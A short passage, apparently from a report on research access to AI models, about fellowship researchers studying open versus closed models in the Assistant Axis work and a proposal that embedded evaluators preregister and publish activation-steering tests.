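Outside researchers who join laboratories through fellowships do not necessarily publish results about closed models. Lu and colleagues carried out the Assistant Axis study through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program but examined only open models, which made it possible for other researchers to repeat the work. Lu's later work on natural language autoencoders did include Claude.

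Laboratories could also host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but report to an outside organisation. None of the studies in the table used this arrangement. With permission to read and steer a model's activations, an evaluator could publish criteria for success in advance and then run the steering tests, instead of only receiving role loadings from the laboratory. The weights would remain private, but the evaluator would need the right to publish the results even if the Assistant Axis failed to appear.
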